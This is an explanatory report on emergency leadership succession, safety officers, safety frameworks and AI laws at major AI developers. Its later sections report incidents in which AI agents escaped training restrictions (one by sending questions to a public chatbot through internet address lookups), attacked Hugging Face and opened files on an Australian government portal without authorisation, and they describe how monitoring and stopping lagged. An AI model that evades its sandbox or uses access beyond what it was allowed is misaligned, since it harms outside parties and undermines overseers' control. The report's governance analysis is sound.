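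Altman told Forbes that he ultimately wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system, according to Agarwal (2026) in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. This is a long-term ambition, so it doesn't help in choosing someone to run the company at short notice.

### The executives below Altman

Outsiders got an unusually good look at OpenAI's second rank in 2026, because much of it changed in five months.

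Fidji Simo had the title "CEO of AGI deployment", AGI being short for artificial general intelligence, and ran OpenAI's products and much of its business. At the start of April she told staff that she was taking several weeks of medical leave because a chronic condition had relapsed. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* describes the memo that divided up her work:

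- Greg Brockman, the president, took over the product organisation.
- Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, Sarah Friar, the finance chief, and Denise Dresser, the revenue chief, split the oversight of business and operations.
- Brad Lightcap stopped being chief operating officer and moved to special projects. Dresser took on most of his old duties and kept her own.

The marketing chief, Kate Rouch, also stepped down to recover from cancer. Gary Briggs, who had covered for her during an earlier leave, took the job temporarily and agreed to recruit a permanent replacement.

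This was a fairly good emergency handover. Staff learned of the absence and the new arrangements together, and Briggs was close to a ready successor because he had done the job before. The arrangement for Dresser looks weaker, because a revenue chief who takes on most of a chief operating officer's work plausibly lacks the time to do both jobs. British nuclear companies have to ask whether this is a problem whenever someone takes on a second role.

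Simo also wrote in her note to staff that she had postponed medical tests throughout her time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work. Her dedication may explain that, but executives are also more likely to put off treatment when nobody can cover for them. A board could learn about its succession plan by asking when each senior manager last took two weeks off.

The arrangement did not last. Simo stepped down in July, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Verge. In August, Dresser left after eight months at the company, and Lightcap announced that he was leaving. By late August, three of the six senior business leaders covered by the April memo (Simo, Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon, Friar and Dresser) had left or were leaving.

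Brockman gained the most from these departures. He already led the product organisation, and a restructuring added almost all of the commercial side. By August he was running OpenAI day to day and reporting only to Altman. Parekh thinks OpenAI did this deliberately, to cut layers of management and high salaries before a stock-market listing planned for 2027. The experts The Verge consulted saw the turnover as a warning sign. Both may be right, since a company can make good use of departures it didn't want.

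Brockman is now the obvious person to take over OpenAI if Altman falls ill. He co-founded the company, knows the technology and already manages most of the operations. He would be a much less reliable choice if the board dismissed Altman, because he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. OpenAI may have no strong emergency successor in that case. The directors would need someone else, probably Friar or Kwon, and would have to find out beforehand whether that person would serve and whether the researchers would stay.

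### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it divides control of the board between two bodies.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a single "Class T" share, which pays nothing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

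A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, "Class F". The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they sell or give away nearly all their other shares.

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, describes how the board's seven directors are chosen. The trust elects three by itself. The shareholders elect another three, and the founders' votes decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

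Dismissing a chief executive takes four votes if all seven directors take part. The trust can be sure of only three. If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was running the company dangerously, they would have to proceed roughly like this:

1. They urge the three directors they control to propose his dismissal.
2. If one of the three refuses, the trustees remove that director and elect someone who agrees with them.
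3. The three directors look for a fourth vote, either from the seventh director or from one of those whom the shareholders elected.
4. If the seventh director votes against them, the trustees can't replace that person unless the nominating committee agrees.

The last step could easily fail. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, notes that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq lets controlled companies put managers on that committee, and Anthropic counts as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board. That power therefore allows managers to sit on a committee that can block the trust.

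NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust cannot, because it can only act through directors. This is a weak criticism, since the same is true of almost any shareholder. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a better one in the Associated Press report, where he points out that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board. In a crisis, the seventh director, whom the trust and the founders must both accept, may hold the deciding vote. This gives each side some protection against the other, but prevents either from acting quickly alone.

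The founders control three seats, so they too need a fourth vote to dismiss or protect a chief executive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold another class of share, with votes on a few special matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The company's charter seems to have protected the trust better before the listing, since loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust without the trust's consent.

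### If Anthropic lost its chief executive tomorrow

If Dario Amodei died suddenly while the other six board seats were full, the remaining directors would be the trust's three directors, two elected by the shareholders, and the seventh director. They could split three to three over his successor. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, no one would have the tie-breaking vote until the board agreed on a successor.

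The trust could help by filling any of its own empty seats, since a vacancy can change who has a majority in an emergency. One seat had been vacant since May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned, and loops complained in October that the trust still hadn't filled it.

In October the trust also had a vacancy among its own trustees. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who were serving: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. They are well qualified to judge whether directors are behaving responsibly, but they would need advice on which engineer could run an AI developer. Four trustees can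 also split evenly, and the rules for resolving a tie should be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

Anthropic's founders would keep their voting power if one of them died. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four of the seven can decide. A deadlock becomes more likely when a founder has just gone, because the remaining six could split three to three. The special share would then vote in the same proportions as the public's shares, so the ordinary shareholders would in effect make the decision. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) overlooks this case when it claims that public shareholders have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run, though that is a fair description of most years.

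The special share lapses only after at least five of the seven founders have been gone from Anthropic for 90 days. After that, thezvi expects the trust to run the company. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats coming up each year. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they also slow shareholders who want to replace a board that has chosen a bad chief executive.

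Anthropic has therefore planned carefully for who will control the votes in 20 years' time, but that does not settle who would run the company if its chief executive left suddenly. The strongest candidate is Daniela Amodei. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that she oversees core operations and that the chief technology officer reports to her. That is more preparation than most finance chiefs have when they step in. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, leads the long-term research, so the board could give him the technical decisions that she might not want to make alone.

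If she became interim chief executive, she would also chair the board and sit on the committee that nominates directors. But advisers on succession recommend that a stand-in who might take the permanent job stay out of the search for it. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director and could chair the board during the interim period. The directors could agree on this now, while it would not look like a judgement on anybody.

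### Google DeepMind

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, without asking shareholders. Alphabet's board can dismiss Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, are Alphabet directors and hold shares that carry ten votes each. Together they have slightly more than half of the votes, so they can replace the whole board if they agree. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagree over Pichai's successor, the other shareholders could decide the outcome.

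Alphabet has no public succession plan, according to The National, which names four plausible successors to Pichai: Ruth Porat (president and chief investment officer), Thomas Kurian (head of Google Cloud), Hassabis, and his DeepMind colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu. That is a large number of candidates by the industry's standards. Pichai also took over from Page at Google in 2015 and at Alphabet in 2019, so the company has some experience of handing over while a founder is still around to help.

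Promoting Hassabis would leave DeepMind without its leader, and Kavukcuoglu is the natural replacement there. If Alphabet's board is considering both men for Pichai's job, it should check that DeepMind's succession plan doesn't rely on the same two people. A leadership gap at DeepMind might well be worse for AI safety than one at Alphabet, since DeepMind's leaders work more closely with the models.

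### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, and his shares carry about 61% of the votes. The board could lawfully dismiss him, but he could start replacing the directors the same day. In practice, he can lose the job only if he agrees to go, dies or becomes too ill to use his votes.

Meta is unusually frank about key-person risk in its filings. In its annual report for 2023, it warned that Zuckerberg and some other managers take part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational aviation, which can cause serious injury and death. It said that losing him could materially harm its operations. Meta's board therefore has good reason to know who would take over, though it doesn't have to disclose the name.

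His death would also raise the question of who would control his votes. Facebook, now Meta, disclosed in the prospectus for its 2012 public share offering that his stock would pass to people or organisations he chose. The number of votes they received would depend on whether the shares kept their extra voting rights. The directors might have to choose a chief executive without knowing whether a new controlling shareholder would accept their choice.

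The National reports that Meta has no public succession plan either, and that Zuckerberg, who is 42, has given no sign of when he might retire. It lists many senior executives, including the president, Dina Powell McCormick, and Javier Olivan, who runs operations. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is 29 and reportedly has Zuckerberg's trust. Inna Kuts, a consultant on executives' public profiles, says people with Wang's mix of money, authority and access are often seen as successors before anyone mentions succession.

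That may be a good way to guess the next permanent chief executive, but an emergency is different. Olivan or Powell McCormick seems better placed to run a company with billions of users for three months, while Wang would know more about whether to release a new model. Meta could have one of the first two run the company and Wang make the decisions about AI, much as the invented chemical company split the job between its finance and technical directors, but it would need to write this down before it lost Zuckerberg.

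### xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June, raising about $86 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. According to filings made with the US communications regulator before the sale, Musk held nearly four-fifths of the votes but a much smaller share of the stock. That much control puts him in a position similar to Zuckerberg's, because the directors who could dismiss him depend on his votes for their seats.

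Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, is the plausible stand-in as head of the parent company. She has helped run it for many years and would probably reassure its customers and staff. Launching rockets is safety-critical, so she also has experience of deciding when not to go ahead. But she has never led an AI developer, and half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026. The more urgent vacancy might therefore be one level down, at xAI, where somebody has to decide what the models may do.

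Musk also runs Tesla, so if he died, at least two large companies would need a new chief executive on the same day. Each board would have to make sure that the other was not considering its preferred candidate.

### Private plans and missing plans

Alphabet and Meta publish no succession plans, so outsiders can't tell whether their boards have privately chosen successors.

Apple was better prepared for succession than its published documents suggested. In February 2011, its shareholders voted down a proposal that would have required the company to publish a succession policy. Six months later Steve Jobs resigned, and Tim Cook, who had already run the company during Jobs's medical leave, took over at once. When Cook stepped down in September 2026, the board chose John Ternus from several strong insiders.

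Stock-exchange rules provide little information about succession planning at the AI developers, because Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are listed on Nasdaq, which has no rule on succession policies, and OpenAI is still private.

Outsiders can learn more from smaller absences. OpenAI covered Simo's leave promptly, which suggests that someone had thought about it, but the arrangement had largely broken down by August. A company could also disclose, without naming anyone, when the board last reviewed its choice of emergency successor and whether that person has ever done the job for a week. Investors and regulators could then distinguish a company that keeps its plan private from one that has no plan.

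### The five developers compared

The last column gives plausible stand-ins, whom the companies have not announced as emergency successors.

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive? | Who controls the board seats? | Is a succession plan public? | Who might stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The OpenAI Foundation | None known, apart from Altman's hope of an AI successor | Greg Brockman, unless the board has dismissed Altman |
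| Anthropic | The board, with four votes if all seven directors take part | The trust for three seats, the founders for three, and both for the seventh | Rules for control after the founders leave, but no known emergency successor | Daniela Amodei, perhaps with Jared Kaplan for technical decisions |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's management for Hassabis, and its board for Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | No | Koray Kavukcuoglu at DeepMind, and Ruth Porat or Thomas Kurian at Alphabet |
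| Meta | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Mark Zuckerberg | No | Javier Olivan or Dina Powell McCormick, with Alexandr Wang for AI |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX's board in principle, though Musk had most of the votes before the listing | Elon Musk | None known | Gwynne Shotwell at SpaceX, and nobody obvious at xAI |

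## Who holds the safety posts at AI developers, and what do the rules require?

An interim chief executive of an AI developer may have to decide within weeks whether a new model is safe to release. Several plausible stand-ins come from operations or finance, so they would depend heavily on whoever leads safety. Anthropic and OpenAI explain how they make such decisions in their *safety frameworks*, published policies that describe which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what it does when it finds them.

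### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its framework, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A 2026 version of the framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, gives the officer at least six duties:

- propose changes to the policy when it needs them
- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
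- review major contracts for consistency with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receive and deal with reports of possible breaches
- decide how to interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear

This post is safety-critical because its holder has the power to approve models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Its experts draft the report, and their colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough, and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

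Two people make the decision unless Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. In that case, the board and the trust have to approve the report.

The policy places some checks on the officer. Staff can report a suspected breach to another executive, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one director. Changes to the policy require approval from the board, which must first consult the trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for an external review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic (2026).

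The policy's governance section commits Anthropic to keeping the post but doesn't specify qualifications for the holder. It also doesn't provide for a deputy, a deadline for filling a vacancy or a handover. Anthropic may have internal rules on these points, but outsiders can't check them.

If the officer resigned a week before a planned release, the chief executive could appoint a replacement that afternoon, approve the release alone or postpone it. Approving it alone seems contrary to the policy, which gives the decision to both of them, but appointing a replacement would satisfy the policy even if the new officer had read none of the evidence. The governance section also has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two, though presumably the board would settle it.

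Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, when the company was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work, according to the website AI Productivity. He succeeded his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish. Anthropic may have replaced Kaplan since.

A co-founder is a sensible choice in one respect, because he can refuse the chief executive without much fear for his career. But Kaplan also led research, so he had to approve work he was partly responsible for. Britain's nuclear regulator asks companies to avoid this kind of conflict. It would get worse in an emergency if Kaplan were still the officer and the board also gave him a lost chief executive's technical decisions, because both approvals could then come from him.

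### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI's equivalent post has less formal power. The head of preparedness leads the technical strategy for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and puts it into practice, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The framework covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems.

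According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

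That definition is useful for a planned absence, because a chief executive about to have surgery can designate someone else to make the decision. It is less useful if the chief executive dies suddenly without designating anyone. An interim chief executive would presumably inherit the power, whether or not they knew anything about the model.

A vacancy would also have different effects at the two companies. If Anthropic has no Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who must approve a release is missing. OpenAI can formally approve a release with nobody in the preparedness post, as long as the advisory group can still make its recommendation. This makes a vacancy less likely to delay the release, but it also makes the post easier to leave empty.

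OpenAI described its procedures again in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group must review.

### How the OpenAI posts changed hands

OpenAI announced its preparedness team in 2023, under the MIT researcher Aleksander Madry. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that the company later moved him to work on AI reasoning, and that other researchers left the team soon afterwards. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* dates the move to mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was head of preparedness for part of the time between Madry's move and Scandinaro's appointment in 2026, although The Hans India describes Scandinaro as Madry's replacement. Public reports don't establish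 whether the post was ever empty, or for how long.

OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, with a salary of up to $555,000. On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take it (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and was previously a product manager at Google DeepMind. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met for the role. He may well be, but there is no published standard to compare him with, as there would be for an airline's director of operations.

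In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams. He told staff he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, according to The Information. The change put more distance between the safety staff and the person who makes the final decision under the framework. It isn't necessarily bad for safety, since a chief executive with no time for the teams would supervise them poorly.

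OpenAI's head of safety systems, who runs the wider department, changed in July. Johannes Heidecke had held the post since Lilian Weng left in 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that he told staff he was leaving and that Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head. She would report to Mia Glaese, whose new job covered both research and safety.

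Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument, because a team that first sees a model a week before its launch can't change much about it. The drawback is that Glaese now has to judge the safety of research that she also has to deliver.

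The change of leadership also came at a bad time. The press reported it on 10 July. By OpenAI's account, its AI agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the next day, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Nothing public suggests that the change contributed to the attack, but the interim head had to deal with a serious incident within days of her appointment becoming public, when a good handover would have been especially useful.

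Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of the month and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI disputed this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The company added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety.

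In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on self-improving AI systems, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. If that is right, he led preparedness for about six months. In its reply, OpenAI did not name a new head of preparedness.

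Assigning each risk to a specialist helps because a biologist is better placed than a generalist to judge a biological threat. But somebody also has to look for dangers that span several specialties, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's computers to steal the genetic sequence of a virus. Constantin worries that no single team now has a view of all the risks together. Jain might be able to provide one, although she also has to run the rest of the safety department.

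According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, also left at about the same time, and some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

In mid-August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the six months before that announcement, the chief executive had stepped back from overseeing safety, the head of safety systems had left and the head of preparedness had reportedly changed jobs.

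Each of these changes may have been reasonable. The British nuclear industry's guide recommends reviewing such changes together, but there is no public record of whether OpenAI did this.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored every framework on every criterion and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

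Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% but combining the best existing practices would have earned 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, such as appointing a risk officer, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

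Few developers' frameworks described a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. OpenAI was not among these four, although it was recruiting a head of preparedness that month. A framework with too little detail about the post to earn any credit is unlikely to specify who covers for its holder.

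Seven of the twelve also scored zero for internal audit. Internal audit matters after a change of leader because auditors who stay in place can tell the board whether the new leader is following the rules.

The study also found that most companies kept wide discretion. They used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Where nobody else has a veto, that discretion probably belongs to the chief executive. A successor who is keener to release models could interpret "as appropriate" differently from their predecessor without breaking any promise.

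The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with an excellent deputy it has never mentioned publicly would get no credit. SaferAI took its criteria from a benchmark that one of the study's own authors had helped develop. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field with so much less experience than nuclear power. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its scores describe an earlier version.

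### What the laws require

Companies' own frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. This helps explain why the laws contain little about succession. Requiring a company to publish and follow its framework doesn't make the company add what the framework leaves out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to regulating who is in charge. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

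Companies that sign the code must also assign responsibility for serious risks throughout the company, from the board to the operational teams. One arrangement the code accepts includes assigning the monitoring of those risks to an executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. Glaese's combined job at OpenAI would not fit that description, and neither would Kaplan's two roles at Anthropic. Both companies have signed the code, so they would need to give the monitoring to someone else or show that another arrangement works as well.

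The code calls for qualified people to carry out model evaluations, but it does not specify qualifications for the executive above them. It does not require a succession plan or notice of a vacancy. Signatories must reassess their framework every year, or sooner if they have grounds to believe they are no longer following it properly. Losing most of the safety leadership at once might trigger an early reassessment, though one resignation probably would not.

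California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. It bars retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger. It does not require a succession plan, set qualifications for a safety chief or require a company to disclose that the post is vacant.

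The law could still affect a vacancy indirectly. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises a safety officer in its published framework and leaves the post empty for six months, the state's attorney general could argue that the company has violated the framework. A company that never promised an officer would not face this risk, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

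Enforcement may also depend on which document contains the promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements, so the company could argue that California cannot enforce a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

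New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each large developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it set no qualifications for them and did not mention deputies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which does not require developers to designate such staff.

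The amended act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The department already requires banks and insurers to appoint a qualified person to run their cybersecurity and report to the board at least once a year. State officials therefore have experience with a rule that requires companies to fill a safety post, if the legislature wants one for AI.

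**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement on AI safety. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but not succession plans or qualifications for safety chiefs. The committee's members could still ask who will approve the next model if the usual person is away.

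## Do AI developers need procedures for emergency leadership change?

The two groups that come closest to arguing for emergency leadership procedures at AI developers each make only part of the case. Business writers want technology companies to have a successor ready, mostly to protect investors. Some people who have worked on AI safety want developers to copy the precautions of nuclear power and aviation, but they mostly mean precautions for machines and working practices rather than leadership.

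Axios' *Nvidia has no obvious successor to Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes the corporate governance expert Charles Elson asking of Huang, "What if he gets hit by a bus?" Business Standard's *Nvidia saga exposes succession and governance risks for founder-led firms* (2026), an Indian newspaper editorial, says OpenAI and Anthropic have similar problems because a few high-profile individuals run them. It covers share prices, political interference and national security, but not what an AI model might do while nobody is in charge.

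David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI after more than three years, argues in *The Atlantic* that AI developers work with far less redundancy than industries such as nuclear power and aviation, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Redundancy in those industries includes people. An airliner, for example, has two pilots. If the same principle applies to AI developers, they need someone ready to replace whoever makes their most dangerous decisions. This conclusion is an inference from the incidents of 2026 and the practice of older industries, and does not appear in the editorial or the summary of Robinson's essay.

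### Decisions that can't wait

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Its task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it sent questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own report, says the agent successfully tested this method with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

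The questions did no obvious harm, but OpenAI was slow to stop the agent. Monitoring software raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer picked up the alert. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, infer from public statements that reviewers are supposed to dismiss an alert as false or pause the activity within 30 minutes. Their report is from Apollo Research, which tests AI developers' safeguards.

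The reviewer needed clear authority to stop the run, delegated at the lowest of the three levels of leadership. A plan for replacing Altman would not have helped, and nothing suggests that he was unavailable that day.

OpenAI then made the much bigger decision to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its systems further. A duty reviewer could hardly order such a pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. An interim chief executive in their first week might have to decide whether to halt most of the company's research, with little idea of how much a halt would cost or how dangerous it would be to continue.

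A developer also needs someone to notify the victims of an incident. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medicine spending got unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened some private files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. Even so, 30 days is a long time to wait before telling a government about a break-in, and the chief executive was in post throughout the delay. A rule that one named official must notify the government within a day would have addressed the delay more directly than a succession plan.

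The July attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence that developers need emergency succession procedures. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents were probably responsible, and until then a stand-in leader wouldn't have known there was a decision to make. OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". If so, even a perfect handover between leaders would be too slow for the first minutes of an attack, and the company also needs an automatic stop.

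US lawmakers may soon add another decision of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues cite two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give emergency powers to the secretaries of commerce and homeland security respectively. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connects the September incident with this push for kill switches. A government order to shut down a model at night would work only if someone at the company had the authority and the passwords to carry it out.

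### Promises that depend on one person

A developer's safety framework can also fail if someone it relies on, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is missing. Most frameworks are vague about who those people are. Stelling and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that, of the twelve companies they assessed, only Microsoft explicitly designated the executives responsible for particular risks. Nine of the twelve scored 25% or less on this point.

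G42 was the only company with a dedicated management committee for AI risk. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. A committee like this can be slow, but if one member is ill, the other three can still meet.

AI developers also have particular reasons to expect to lose a leader suddenly. Their leaders are famous, and many people fear what they are building. In April 2026, Fortune published a report on a 20-year-old accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman.

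A contested dismissal creates a different problem, because nobody knows how long the new leader will last. OpenAI reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, five days after dismissing him in November 2023. If the company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems during those five days, a researcher might not have known whose orders to follow.

A board can't prevent every leadership revolt, but it can keep the most urgent safety decisions separate from the dispute. For example, it could leave the power to halt and restart models with the head of safety and a named director until the dispute is over. They would keep that power whichever side won, so researchers would at least know whom to call about a dangerous run.

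### The objections

Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm and a former Nvidia executive, said Huang believed a succession plan could divide the leadership team, according to Outlook India. This worry is reasonable, and the risk may be greater at an AI developer, where a disappointed candidate can join a rival within weeks and take colleagues along.

But the rivalry is mainly over who gets the permanent job. A board can name an emergency successor for 30 days and rule that person out of the search, as advisers already suggest. Huang's alternative also had a drawback. According to Axios, it left nobody else with a wide view of the company.

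Michael Monaghan, whose firm invests in companies run by their founders, told Axios that he did not "really believe there is such thing as succession" at the largest of them. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, cites Uber as a counterexample because he thinks it did far better after Travis Kalanick left. Kowitt (2026), in *Jensen Huang may prove that the ‘irreplaceable CEO’ is a myth*, sees the difficulty for a successor as having to run a company built around someone who has gone. That describes the permanent job well, but a stand-in for two weeks has an easier task, which is mostly to keep the company from doing anything dangerous or irreversible.

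Regulators know what certificate an airline's chief pilot needs, but there is no equivalent for leaders of AI developers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there is no settled science of developing AI safely and that all the companies are improvising. General advice to boards doesn't fill the gap. *The Succession Challenge Nobody Is Talking About* (Sharp and McFetridge, 2026) recommends looking for fluency in AI, which includes asking the right business questions about it. A candidate could have this fluency and still not know whether to restart a model that has broken out of its test environment.

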